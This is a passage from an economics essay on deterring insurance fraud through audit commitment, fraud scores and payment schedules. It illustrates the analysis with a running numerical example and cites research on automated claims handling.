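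| Change to the example | False claims without commitment | Audit probability without commitment | Cost without commitment | Cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 0.50 | 11,111 | 5,000 |
| Fine of 3,000 | 11.1 | 0.25 | 11,111 | 2,500 |
| Audits cost 10 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1,010 | 500 |
| Losses and payments of 200 | 45 | 0 | 9,000 | 1,667 |

Graetz and colleagues also find that the cost of an audit affects the amount of cheating but not the chance that a suspicious return is audited. In their model, though, larger fines reduce cheating, because the tax authority collects them and so gains more from each audit. If the insurer in the example could keep its fine of 1,000, it would audit once 5% of claims were false, and the number of false claims would fall from 11.1 to about 5.3. Charging caught liars for the audit, as German insurers can, would reduce the number only to 10.

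The number of opportunists doesn't affect the number of false claims either, as long as there are enough opportunists. Whether there are 45 or 450, they file 11.1 false claims in total, and each lies less often in the larger group. Graetz and colleagues reach the same result for taxpayers but warn against basing policy on it. If there are fewer than 11 opportunists, audits never pay for themselves and all of them lie.

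Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies have failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime, and suggests this could be because inspectors relax when punishments rise. This is suggestive, but the studies would find the same thing if criminals knew little about the penalties. The prediction also requires the insurer to adjust its audits fully to the amount of fraud. If it audited a third of claims out of habit, a fine of 3,000 would deter everybody.

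The last row of the table shows a problem for insurers that settle small claims by software. When a claim is worth 200, an audit that costs 100 pays for itself only if at least half of claims are false. Even if all 45 opportunists lie, only 31% of claims are false, so the insurer never audits and the opportunists always lie. The same is true of any claim below about 322. The previous section recommended occasional random audits for claims as small as 50, but an audit that costs 100 can never pay for itself on such a claim, so the insurer will carry out those audits only if it is committed to them.

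Cheaper audits seem a better investment than commitment in this example. An insurer that cannot commit to auditing but cuts the cost of an audit to 10 spends 1,010, while one that can commit but still pays 100 per audit spends 5,000. AI could well make audits this cheap, since it can read receipts and telephone shops at very little cost. The comparison assumes that a cheap audit finds the truth as reliably as an expensive one, which is doubtful when evidence is easy to forge.

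### Policies that give the insurer a reason to audit

An insurer that cannot commit to auditing can still write a policy that makes audits more worthwhile, for example by raising the payment so that each lie it catches saves it more. Schiller reports Martin Boyer's surprising result that, in a competitive market where insurers cannot commit to audits, the best policy pays people more than they lost. If the insurer in the example paid 1,200 for a loss of 1,000, audits would save as much as they cost once 8.3% of claims were false, and the number of false claims would fall from 11.1 to 9.1.

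The dissertation *Models of insurance fraud* reaches this result for false reports of car theft and argues for letting insurers overcompensate their customers. It also finds that the size of the penalty does not affect the best contract. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* finds that when people can only exaggerate a real loss, the best policy overpays large losses and on average underpays small ones.

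It is hard to recommend any of this to an insurer. In the example, paying 1,200 would save only about 200 on fraud and audits, but would give honest claimants 20,000 more, which they and other policyholders would have to fund through premiums. The owner of an old bicycle would also be better off without the bicycle. Schiller's model avoids this last problem by assuming that policyholders cannot affect the chance of a loss.

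Distorted contracts also appear outside insurance. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies a principal who does not know an agent's production costs and cannot commit to auditing him, so the contract must give her a reason to audit and him a reason to comply. The best contract requires a high-cost agent to produce more than he would if the principal knew his costs. She also audits more often than a principal who can commit. In the running example, the probability that a claim is audited is the same with or without commitment, but the number of audits rises from 50 to 56 without it because there are more claims.

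Insurers could instead recover the cost of audits by paying less on honest claims. *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) considers an insurer that searches the details of an audited claim for a clause that lets it pay less, even when the claimant is honest. If these cuts average 5% of the payment, an audit of an honest claim recovers 50 of its cost of 100. The insurer in the example is then willing to audit even when there is less fraud, and the number of false claims falls to 5.6. If the cuts average 10%, every audit covers its cost and fraud disappears, but honest claimants lose about 5,000 in total.

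Bourgeon and Picard prove that an insurer that can commit should never nitpick. They conclude that widespread nitpicking is a sign that insurers cannot commit. I would treat that as weak evidence, because an insurer might nitpick just to save money. But their result suggests a danger for AI claims handlers, which can search the small print of every policy at almost no cost. If a designer judges the system by how much money each audit saves, the system may come to rely on cutting payouts to honest claimants.

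Mistakes in audits can have a similar effect. *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?*, a thesis summary from the Institut Louis Bachelier, reports that the possibility of punishing honest claimants by mistake makes the threat of an audit credible. *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (Pollrich, 2015) likewise finds that imperfect audits can give a principal, such as an insurer, more reason to audit, though few regulators would accept this as a reason to make audits less accurate.

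Another way to make the promise credible is to limit what the auditing party knows. In *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015), a buyer deals with a supplier whose costs may be low or high. If the supplier's choice of contract revealed its costs, the buyer would learn nothing from an audit. The supplier therefore reports its costs in confidence to a mediator, who picks a contract partly at random and tells the buyer whether to audit. One contract always comes with a recommendation to audit, and both low-cost and high-cost suppliers sometimes receive it. When the buyer sees that contract, she cannot tell which kind of supplier she is facing, and the penalties she may collect are enough to make the audit worthwhile.

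An AI claims handler could act as the mediator by taking a claimant's statement and passing only a recommendation to the audit team. However, this works only if some people in the audited group owe a penalty, and in Pollrich's model these include suppliers who told the mediator the truth. If every claim is true, hiding information from the audit team won't make its audits profitable, and an insurer could hardly fine truthful customers to cover the cost.

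### Does software supply the commitment?

These models assume human decision-makers. Software can prevent people from acting on the temptation to skip an audit, provided nobody can change the code. An adjuster reconsiders whether to audit as each claim arrives, but a program that selects half of all claims for audit will keep selecting half, however many audits find nothing. The insurer can also have the program block payment of a selected claim until somebody enters the audit result, and log every step.

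In one respect, software may make a promise to audit easier to break, because the insurer controls the code. Managers who want a human department to audit less have to instruct many people, some of whom will tell outsiders, whereas one engineer can lower a deployed model's audit rate by changing a setting that no claimant can see. The insurer may even break its promise without anyone deciding to. Suppose it retrains its model every month to minimise the total cost of claims and audits. After several months in which audits find no fraud, the training data will show audits costing money and saving none, so the new model will do fewer of them. Fraud will then return, and the system will move back towards the equilibrium without commitment.

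After selecting a claim, the insurer still has to investigate it. If the insurer cuts its team of investigators from ten to two, the program will still select half of all claims, and the investigators will get through them by asking one question and ticking a box. Anyone who checks the log will conclude that the insurer kept its promise, even though the audits have become superficial.

An insurer that has bound itself to an audit policy gains little if claimants don't believe it. Suppose it fixes the audit probability at 0.5, but opportunists think it is 0.3. All 45 opportunists will lie, and the insurer will spend nearly 30,000 on audits and false claims. This is much worse than having no commitment, since an insurer free to respond could audit all 145 claims for 14,500. Opportunists would presumably correct their mistake as more of them paid fines, but the insurer would lose money in the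 meantime, so it should make its promise believable before making it binding.

So software can carry out a commitment, but something else has to prevent the insurer from changing the software. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) suggests one possibility. In its model, a regulator sets a pollution standard for a firm and may inspect the firm first. Even if she can commit to standards but not to inspections, she can make an inspection credible by committing to a standard that applies if she skips it and is so strict that the firm would refuse to operate, leaving her with nothing. Committing to the consequences of skipping an inspection is at least as good for her as committing only to inspections.

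An insurer could similarly sign a contract to pay 150 to a charity whenever its program selects a claim and no completed audit follows. Skipping the audit would then save the insurer 100 but cost it 150. The money should not go to the claimant, since that would reward liars whom the insurer failed to audit. Such a contract goes beyond what Ahmadzadeh proves, because the regulator in the model cannot use payments and does best by always inspecting after certain reports and never after others.

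An audit policy with random selection is normally hard to enforce because, as Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits*, it is extremely difficult to monitor whether anyone is following it. An insurer that doesn't audit a claim can always say the claim wasn't selected. A recorded draw removes this excuse by turning a vague duty to audit half of all claims into a definite duty to audit each claim drawn. Strausz gives some theoretical support for this in *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization*, which shows that a contract can ease the problem if its terms depend on a random signal that arrives partway through.

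### Making the promise checkable

If claimants could see how often an insurer audited, concern for its reputation might keep it honest. In the example, breaking the promise saves the insurer 5,000 in the first year. Once opportunists find out, the insurer returns to the equilibrium without commitment, which costs it 6,111 more every year, so even a fairly impatient company should prefer to keep its word. But a claimant sees only what happens to her own claim, so the insurer may go on cheating for years before a pattern emerges.

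The simplest remedy is for the insurer to publish how many claims it receives and how many audits it completes, which it can do without revealing which claims it will audit. But the figures need checking. Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment around the concern that an inspection agency may have an incentive to announce high inspection probabilities. Insurers have the same incentive. Bourgeon and Picard note that if audited claimants received a bonus, the insurer would profit by hiding how many claims it had verified, so honest figures would matter even more.

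An outside reviewer with access to the logs could check fairly easily whether the insurer audits at the promised rate. If that rate is 50% and there are 100 claims, the number of audits will typically vary by about 5 through luck alone, so a total of 45 wouldn't show that the insurer broke its promise. With 10,000 claims, the number will vary by only about 50, so an insurer that completed 4,800 audits instead of 5,000 would have a hard time blaming chance. Monitoring a random policy is therefore much more practical for a system that handles thousands of claims than for a small office. The reviewer would also need to know about each change to the model, and to repeat a few audits to check that the investigators had actually done them.

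A separate audit budget deals with the temptation more directly. The insurer could put the money for the year's audits in advance into a fund that it cannot spend on anything else. Skipping an audit would then save it nothing. The full capacity of 73 audits that the previous section called for would cost 7,300, still much less than 11,111. The fund must not return unspent money to the insurer at the end of the year, or the insurer will again be tempted to skip audits.

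Picard proposes a version of this for a whole industry, in which insurers jointly fund a common agency that takes over the cost of monitoring. If the agency paid 90 of the 100 that each audit costs, the insurer in the example would behave as if audits cost 10, and only about one false claim would arrive. The total cost, including the agency's share, would be about 5,556, half the cost without commitment.

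Schiller objects that this will not work in an unregulated market. Insurers would have to pay the agency before they compete for customers, and competition would then push premiums too low for them to recover the money. A compulsory levy might solve this. It is less clear whether insurers would set up an agency voluntarily. Boccard and Legros, in *Audit Competition in Insurance Oligopolies*, find that insurers benefit from a joint agency only when competition between them is moderate.

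A central body does not always reduce fraud. Boyer (2000), in *Centralizing Insurance Fraud Investigation*, compares a market where each insurer investigates its own claims with one where a single bureau conducts every audit, and gives conditions under which the bureau leads to more fraud. Policyholders may still be better off, and always are if the bureau's investigations cost the same as the industry average. Regulators should therefore consider total costs as well as the number of false claims.

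An insurer could also give the audit decision to somebody with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment by handing its audit policy to a manager and paying him according to publicly observable totals. If it keeps control of the audits and commits itself to the same totals, it does worse. An insurer might hire an outside firm and pay it for each completed audit, whatever the audit finds.

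Schiller objects to this too. Once the claims have arrived, the insurer and the firm can both gain by renegotiating their contract to allow fewer audits and sharing the savings. The model also ignores the risk that the firm will not do the work properly. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, add that an auditor whose independence is easily compromised may be useless, and that even very stiff sanctions on fraud do not help then. Pollrich questions whether the benefits of independent auditors come from solving the commitment problem, since earlier papers compared using such auditors with contracts that were not the best available.

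Paying such a firm, or judging an audit team, by the number of liars caught would be a mistake. A team that audits 10% of claims when there are 45 liars will catch about 4.5, the same number as a team that does far more work by auditing 45% when there are 10 liars. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only the number of offenders its agent detects. When several levels of monitoring lead to the same number, the authority can get the agent to choose only the lowest. Public reports can have the same weakness. The Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts' *IFB Semi-Annual Report* (2026) meets a legal duty to report on court activity resulting from the bureau's investigations. Court cases show that some liars get caught, but an opportunist who wants to know his chances of being caught would learn more from an audit rate.

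Most of the support for these remedies comes from models rather than from insurers that have tried them. Taxation offers a partial precedent. Graetz and colleagues describe a programme in which the US Internal Revenue Service selected taxpayers at random and audited their returns line by line. The agency used the results to learn what careful audits could detect and to help decide which other returns to examine, so the programme did not rely on promises.

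An insurer has a similar reason to audit some claims at random, because the results would show how much fraud its AI claims handler was missing. If the insurer valued that information at 40 per audit, an audit would be worthwhile once 6% of claims were false, and the number of false claims in the example would fall from 11.1 to about 6.4.

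## Using fraud scores to choose which claims to audit

The insurer in the running example chooses its audits at random, so once it has deterred every opportunist it checks 50 honest people a year. An AI claims handler can do better because it has information about each claim before it decides whether to audit. It can compare two versions of the claimant's story, or notice that the claim shares a bank account with an earlier suspicious one. A fraud score combines such signs into a number that rises with the probability that the claim is false, and the insurer can audit the highest-scoring claims. How much this saves depends mainly on whether liars can keep their scores down. Suppose for now that they can't, and that the insurer keeps its word about which claims it audits.

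### Ranking claims and choosing a cut-off

Dionne and colleagues worked out how an insurer should use such signs, which they call red flags. For every combination of flags that a claim might raise, the insurer estimates how often that combination occurs among false claims and how often among honest ones. It divides the first figure by the second to get a likelihood ratio, then ranks the combinations by that ratio. The figures below are invented to fit the running example.

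| Flags on the claim | Share of false claims | Share of honest claims | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 96% | 0.5 |
| Story changes when retold | 25% | 3% | 8.3 |
| Link to an earlier suspicious claim | 15% | 0.8% | 18.8 |
| Both | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |

The ranking does not depend on how common fraud is, but the probability that a particular claim is false does. If a share m of all claims is false, the odds that a claim with likelihood ratio r is false are

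r × m / (1 − m)

When the insurer never audits and 31% of claims are false, a claim with a changed story and no link has about a 79% chance of being false. That chance would fall to about 8% if only 1% of claims were false.

Dionne and colleagues prove that the cheapest strategy is to set a cut-off in the ranking, audit every claim above it and pay every claim below it without a check. If the insurer moves audits from a combination of signals with a low ratio of liars to honest claimants to one with a high ratio, it can catch the same share of liars while checking fewer honest claimants. It should therefore audit every claim with the highest ratio before auditing any with the next highest.

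In the example, the insurer could audit every claim that raises at least one flag. It would then audit 50% of false claims, which is the deterrence probability, so the opportunists would stay honest. It would also audit 4% of honest claims, which comes to 4 audits a year instead of 50, at a cost of 400 instead of 5,000.

The insurer now follows a fixed rule, since two claims with the same flags always get the same treatment, but claimants still can't predict who will be audited. An opportunist does not know whether his story will change when he retells it or what links the system will find, so to him the chance of an audit is still 50%. The rule is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that random audits beat fixed rules. Dionne and colleagues use this uncertainty to explain why real insurers tend to audit certain claims systematically, although theory recommends auditing at random.

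The argument fails if an opportunist can foresee which flags a false claim will raise. He would then file only false claims that raised none, and the insurer would pay them all. The argument does not require him to be ignorant of the audit rate or to know it exactly. Dionne and colleagues also consider policyholders who guess their chances of being audited from the claims they have heard about. The cut-off rule still holds, because more audits lead these policyholders to expect more audits.

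A score that flags exactly half of liars leaves no margin for error. Auditing 2% of the unflagged claims as well would create a small margin by raising an opportunist's chance of an audit to 51%, and would add only about two audits a year.

### Audits that lose money

Dionne and colleagues show that an insurer using a fraud score should usually audit some claims even when the expected saving is less than the cost of the audit. An audit avoids payment if the claim is false, and it also adds to the risk that every potential liar faces. When the expected saving just covers the cost, this added risk is a further benefit, so the insurer should also audit some claims slightly lower in the ranking. The proof assumes that the probability of fraud rises in small steps from one combination of flags to the next, which is reasonable when there are many combinations.

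Suppose one opportunist in the example misjudges his chances and lies, so 1% of claims are false. Auditing a claim with a changed story and no link then saves 78 on average but costs 100. A manager looking only at these figures would stop auditing such claims, saving about 22 on each of roughly three audits a year. But an opportunist's chance of being audited would fall from 50% to 25%. All 45 opportunists would then lie, and the insurer would pay about 34 of their false claims.

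Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer should not run its special investigation unit, the team that examines suspicious claims, as a profit centre. A unit judged by the money it recovers will drop audits that deter fraud but don't uncover any.

Bonuses for catching liars cause a related problem when the insurer can tell groups of policyholders apart. The best policy uses a lower cut-off for a group if false claims are more common in it and fall more when audits increase. The hit rate will then generally differ between groups. Investigators who are paid the same bonus for every liar they catch will concentrate on the group with the highest hit rate and neglect the others. Dionne and colleagues suggest a larger bonus where success is less likely. That could work if some fraud remains, as it does in their model, but a bonus for catching liars can't motivate investigators whose audits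 have deterred everyone.

The scoring models in use appear to leave out this second benefit. In health care, auditors use scores to select practitioners or claims that are likely to be fraudulent. *Audit Policies Under the Sentinel Effect* finds that current algorithms for doing this omit the "sentinel effect", by which an audit influences people other than those audited, and presents an algorithm that includes it.

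A more accurate fraud score lets the insurer audit the same share of liars while auditing fewer honest claimants. Banulescu-Radu and Kougblenou (2025), in *Data Science for Insurance Fraud Detection*, compare older statistical methods with machine learning, including versions of each that weigh mistakes by their cost. They find that machine learning predicts fraud more accurately and can reduce the costs of fraud further, but they stress that it still needs expert knowledge and human analysis. The insurer also still has to choose the score above which it audits claims. To do that, a designer needs to estimate a liar's chance of being audited and compare it with the deterrence probability.

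### What a score could save a European car insurer

Dionne and colleagues applied their model to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. They started with 857 files that claims handlers had referred to the investigation unit. Of these, 673 involved established or suspected fraud, and the study counted them all as fraudulent. It compared them with the other 184 files and 945 ordinary files that showed no sign of fraud.

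Dionne and colleagues then used a statistical model to identify 13 useful flags, including falsified documents, reluctance to provide originals, changes to the initial claim and pressure for a quick settlement. Each flag can be on or off, which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations. They ranked all of these, assuming that the flags occur independently within each group of claims. They also adjusted the sample so that 8% of claims were false, the estimated rate across the company's business.

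The average claim cost the insurer €1,284, and an audit cost €280. The best cut-off was the 194th combination from the bottom of the ranking. With this cut-off, the insurer would audit only 9.23% of files, because most claims raise few flags or none. The table compares this policy with auditing every claim and auditing none.

| Policy | Share of false claims audited | Share of honest claims audited | Cost of fraud and audits per policyholder |
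|---|---|---|---|
| Audit nothing | 0% | 0% | €22.60 |
| Audit above the best cut-off | 67% | 4% | €13.21 |
| Audit everything | 100% | 100% | €61.60 |

The hit rate would be 57.8%. For about 500,000 claims, the total cost would fall from €642 million to €621 million. This €21 million saving is 41% of the €51 million that false claims cost the company.

These results come from a model and are not savings that the company achieved. This run ignores deterrence by assuming that 8% of claims remain false however many the insurer audits, so it includes none of the loss-making audits that the theory recommends. At the cut-off, a claim has about a 22% chance of being false, and 22% of €1,284 is about €280, which just covers the cost of the audit.

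Deterrence could make the saving much larger. If claimants knew that two thirds of false claims led to an audit, a fine of about €640 would deter a risk-neutral opportunist. If this stopped all false claims, the same cut-off would cost the insurer only about €5.4 million a year in audits of honest claims. This calculation is an illustration, and it assumes that all claimants believe the policy and don't learn to avoid being flagged.

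The 67% figure may also be too optimistic for an automated system. The study's labels include suspected fraud, and they come from files that people had already picked out, which can bias a score. The two flags with the most weight were both fraud alerts, one from an expert and one from an outside organisation. An insurer that replaces its adjusters with software may lose some of these alerts unless it finds another way to produce them.

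The study also found that fraud seemed more common among some policyholders. For example, among owners whose cars did not seem too expensive for their income, it estimated that 10% of claims were false for those without damage cover and 5.8% for those with it. The best cut-off was the 157th combination for the first group and the 250th for the second. An honest driver without damage cover could therefore be audited on fewer warning signs. This lowers the insurer's costs, but the driver might reasonably object.

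### When liars learn to avoid the flags

Some opportunists will find out what raises suspicion and avoid it. They might rehearse a story so that it stays the same, or open a new bank account. Dionne and colleagues allow for this by giving each liar some probability s of being able to switch a flag off. If the flag would otherwise appear on a share a of false claims and a share h of honest ones, and all liars have the same ability, it remains informative as long as

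(1 − s) × a > h

In the running example, a is 50% and h is 4% for the score as a whole. The flags would still carry some information if liars could avoid them 90% of the time. A cut-off rule also remains optimal when liars differ in ability. The insurer then ranks claims as if they came from a representative liar, giving more weight to the types of liar it saves the most by deterring.

A flag can be informative and still not deter anyone. Suppose liars can avoid the flags 40% of the time, so that the score flags only 30% of false claims. If the insurer still audits only flagged claims, all 45 opportunists will lie. It will catch 13.5 of them on average and pay the other 31.5. Yet 77% of its audits will uncover a false claim, so the system will seem to work well to anyone who looks only at the audits.

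The insurer can restore deterrence by also auditing some unflagged claims at random. Write r for the share of these that it audits. An opportunist's total chance of an audit is then

0.3 + 0.7r

which reaches 0.5 when r is 28.6%. The insurer would audit the 4 honest claims with flags and about 27 of the 96 without, or 31 in total. This is nearly eight times as many as before liars learned to avoid the flags, but still fewer than the 50 it needs with no score. It also fits the theorem of Dionne and colleagues, who allow random audits at the cut-off, because all the unflagged claims in the example look alike. If a real score can still distinguish between them, the insurer should lower its cut-off first and choose at random only among claims that it cannot tell apart.

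However, 31 audits are enough only if every opportunist has the same 30% chance of being flagged, as they would if they all tried to avoid the flags without knowing whether they would succeed. Suppose instead that 18 of the 45 know exactly how to avoid every flag and the other 27 have no idea. The average chance is still 30%, but the 18 experts can be caught only by the random audits, which check 28.6% of unflagged claims. They would all lie, and the insurer would pay about 13 of their claims. To deter them, it would have to audit half of the unflagged claims, so using the score would not save it any audits.

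A vendor's reported average detection rate for a score can therefore be a poor guide to how much the score deters lying. The designer should ask how likely the most skilful group of liars is to be flagged. This especially matters if claimants can buy or share software that prepares claims, because a trick that works for one claimant will soon be available to the rest. Random audits of unflagged claims are the part of the policy that claimants cannot avoid by using such software to change their claims.

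If a designer can audit a feature that liars can fake, it may be better to keep the feature in the score, and check it often enough, than to remove it. Removing a useful feature because some people fake it hurts the honest people it would have helped. Removal is the usual advice in strategic classification, the study of how to classify people who change their features in response to the classifier. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, argue that this advice follows from giving the decision-maker no way to check.

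They give the example of a lender that considers an applicant's reported assets. Getting the loan is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so getting caught leaves him 2 worse off than getting the loan. Faking the assets costs 0.2, while qualifying honestly by earning a credential costs 0.6. If the lender checks 5% of asset reports, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it checks 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and he earns the credential instead, even though the assets are just as easy to fake.

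A claims handler could treat receipts the same way, still giving credit for them but calling the shop in a random share of cases. Insurance differs from lending in that someone without a loss has no honest way to qualify for a payment, so the alternative to a false claim is no claim. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that when people differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best policy may deter some and tolerate fraud by the rest, so some remaining fraud does not prove that the audits have failed.

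### Scores without commitment

All this assumes that the insurer will carry out audits that lose money. The score can make it less willing to do so, because unflagged claims seem even less likely to be fraudulent than claims in general. Schiller studies an insurer that decides whether to audit only after seeing the claim and whether it was flagged.

Such an insurer starts auditing once 10% of all claims are false if it has no score, and once 10% of flagged claims are false if it has one. If the score flags a share φ of false claims and a share δ of honest ones, Schiller's result implies that using it multiplies the number of false claims by δ/φ. In the example, the number falls from 11.1 to about 0.9. A score that never flags an honest claim would eliminate fraud.

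This result requires the share of false claims that the score flags to be at least as high as the deterrence probability. Otherwise, auditing every flagged claim isn't enough to deter opportunists. Schiller suggests that insurers would then also audit less suspicious claims until liars faced a high enough risk. Without commitment, though, the insurer will audit unflagged claims only when enough of them are false. If the score in the example flags just 30% of false claims, these extra audits begin once opportunists file about 15.2 false claims, which is more than the 11.1 they would file if the insurer had no score.

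The table shows the cost of audits and false claims in each case. Both scores flag 4% of honest claims. (For the middle row without commitment, the score must flag slightly more than 50% of false claims, because at exactly 50% there are also equilibria with more fraud.)

| Score | Cost without commitment | Cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,111 | 5,000 |
| Flags 50% of false claims | 889 | 400 |
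| Flags 30% of false claims | 11,524 | 3,143 |

A good score saves this insurer more than commitment does, since a score alone cuts the cost to 889 and commitment alone cuts it only to 5,000. But if liars have learned to avoid being flagged, the score leaves an insurer that can't commit to audits slightly worse off than having no score. The weak score would still save the insurer money if it could commit to random audits of unflagged claims. A separate audit budget should therefore cover these random audits too.

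A score may also tempt the insurer to settle. Schiller notes that once an insurer has seen the signal, it can save the cost of an audit by making a deal with the policyholder. In the example, the handler might offer a flagged claimant 950 immediately if she gives up the rest of her claim. An honest claimant who needs the money might accept, and the insurer would save 150 compared with auditing her claim and paying it in full. But an opportunist would then collect 950 if the score flagged him and 1,000 if it did not, so the threat of an audit would no longer deter him. An AI claims handler can make such offers in seconds, and might well learn to do so if it is trained to close claims cheaply. The designer should forbid it to settle any claim that the policy has selected for audit.

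Schiller (2006), the journal version of the study, adds that a detection system reduces the need to pay claimants more than they lost, the unattractive remedy that theory otherwise recommends for an insurer without commitment. The working paper argues that an outside supplier has to build the system and charge for each claim it scores, because price competition would stop insurers from recovering its fixed cost, as it would with a jointly funded agency. This works only if the market is large enough to spread the cost.

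### Fixed thresholds and fixed numbers of winners

The scores discussed so far help to decide whom to audit, but benefits offices and charities often use a score to decide who gets help, based partly on information that applicants supply. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) compares two ways of using such a score. In one, everybody who scores above a fixed threshold receives the benefit. In the other, a fixed number of places go to the applicants with the highest scores. The office can carry out only a limited number of audits, and a person caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine.

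With a fixed threshold, the best policy is never to audit a successful applicant whose known details prove that she would have qualified anyway, always to audit a report that cannot be true, and to audit all other successful applicants with equal probability. The probabilities should be equal because every lie that takes a person over the threshold earns the same benefit, so liars would choose whichever one the office audited least, much as they choose among claim sizes.

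This result is compatible with Dionne and colleagues' advice to audit suspicious claims more often, because the two results rest on different assumptions about what liars control. Estornell and colleagues assume that a person can freely report anything for the self-reported details, so a liar can always pick the version least likely to be audited. Red flags help only to the extent that liars can't choose them. An insurer can combine the two approaches by auditing more often when a flag outside the claimant's control appears, and equally often across stories that claimants can freely choose between.

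A fixed number of places makes the problem much harder, because whether a lie succeeds depends on what everyone else reports. A lie that nearly always wins a place is more tempting than one that seldom does, so equal audit rates may waste audits on lies that few people would want to tell. When the office catches a liar, the place goes to somebody else. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with four applicants, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

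Auditing all the winners with equal probability is still a reasonable choice. If a fund has 100 grants to give and the fine equals the value of a grant, 50 audits are enough to keep everybody honest, which is the same deterrence probability of 0.5 as in the running example. With only 30 audits, a liar might gain up to 0.4 of a grant more than under the best possible policy. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual difference may be much smaller. Equal auditing is also the best policy if the office wants honesty to be each applicant's best choice whatever the others do.

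Ordinary insurance claims are closer to the fixed-threshold case, because paying one valid claim does not prevent the insurer from paying another. But an insurer can make it harder to choose what to audit by capping the number of audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that choosing which features to audit becomes computationally hard when people can fake overlapping sets of features and inspections are strictly capped. The problem is no longer computationally hard if the decision-maker instead pays for each inspection. A designer who can buy extra audits at a known price should therefore prefer doing so to setting a fixed quota.

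Estornell and colleagues show that even for a simple policy, calculating exactly how much a liar could still gain is very hard in general, even with two applicants. Repeated simulation gives a good estimate if the office can easily work out the lowest score that each applicant might truly have. Their standard is also weak, because they check only whether one person would gain by lying while everybody else is honest. Das and colleagues instead protect the insurer against the worst equilibrium, in which many people may lie at once.

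This difference affects how many investigators the insurer needs. In the running example, an insurer using a score that flags half of false claims can deter opportunists with 4 audits a year. But if all 45 opportunists lied together, the score would flag 26.5 claims on average, and auditing only 4 of them would deter nobody. To rule out this outcome, the insurer needs capacity for about 27 audits, compared with 73 without a score.

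## Adjusting payments when evidence is cheap to fake

An audit deters lying only if it can uncover the truth, and some claims are hard to check. A sprained neck may not show on a scan, and nobody can inspect food that the claimant threw away last week. The insurer then has to base its payment on evidence that the claimant supplied and may have faked. Economists study this problem with models of costly state falsification, in which faking is possible but takes effort. Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg wrote an early paper on such models in 1989, and Crocker and Morgan's *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (1998) applied the idea to insurance. In the basic version the insurer never audits, so it can adjust only how the payment rises with the amount claimed.

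### How much a claimant exaggerates

Suppose a claimant has lost x and claims y. Write k for the slope of the payment, meaning the extra money she receives for each extra unit she claims. Under full coverage k is 1. Making the exaggeration convincing costs her

(g/2)(y − x)²

where a higher g means that evidence is harder to fake. A tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing, but each further unit costs more than the last, perhaps because the story becomes less plausible and needs more support. The next unit costs her g(y − x) and brings in k, so she stops when

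y − x = k/g

By then she has put effort worth k²/(2g) into faking. With g at 0.01 and full coverage, she inflates her claim by 100 and wastes effort worth 50. If new software makes faking ten times easier, so that g is 0.001, she inflates it by 1,000 and wastes 500. Easier faking therefore leads to more wasted effort, because she fakes so much more.

The formula does not include the claimant's true loss, so everybody inflates by the same amount. An insurer that knew g could allow for this by deducting 100 from every claim in the first case. Claimants who exaggerated would then get what they had lost, but would each have wasted 50 to get it. A truthful claimant would get 100 less than she had lost.

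| Difficulty of faking (g) | Slope (k) | Inflation | Wasted effort | Shortfall of a truthful claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 125 | 250 |

In the third row, a truthful claimant who lost 1,000 would receive nothing. Halving the slope halves the inflation and cuts both the waste and the truthful claimant's shortfall to a quarter of their previous size.

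### Why the best contract pays too much for small losses

The drawback of a flatter schedule is that payments no longer keep up with losses, which is what people buy insurance for. A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Let D be the amount a policyholder would pay to be rid of all uncertainty about the size of her loss, and F the effort she would waste under full coverage. Among straight-line schedules, and if the burden of a risk grows with the square of its size, the best slope is

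D / (D + F)

If D is 200, the best slope is 0.8 when g is 0.01 and 0.29 when g is 0.001. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that when evidence is cheap to fake, an insurer should make payments depend much less on what claimants submit.

Crocker and Morgan found that the best contract overpays small losses and underpays large ones. Suppose losses of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 are equally common and the insurer wants to pay 1,000 on average. If payments rise by half as much as losses, it pays 750, 1,000 and 1,250. Lowering all three payments by 250 would avoid overpaying anyone, but it would leave people poorly covered on average. They would also exaggerate just as much, because exaggeration depends only on how steeply payments rise with losses. The best contract also tolerates some exaggeration, since in this model only paying everybody the same would stop it completely.

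Paying 750 for a loss of 500 is dangerous if people can invent or cause losses. Crocker and Morgan assume that the insurer can see whether a loss occurred, which is reasonable for a collision with a police report but not for a missing bicycle. *Insurance design and arson-type risks* (2021) studies policyholders who can deliberately make the damage worse. It proves that the best contract is a generalised form of deductible that never gives them a reason to do so. The payment has no sudden jumps and never rises faster than the cost of causing the damage, including extras such as the price of a sledgehammer. *On the Design of Optimal Insurance Policies under Manipulation of Audit Cost* (Picard, 2000) finds that an ordinary deductible is best when policyholders can inflate claims by deliberately worsening the damage and the cost of an audit is fixed.

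An insurer that can audit but cannot commit to auditing should instead overpay large losses, though *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* adds that the overpayment should shrink as the loss grows. Before adjusting payments, a designer therefore has to determine whether audits can establish the size of a loss.

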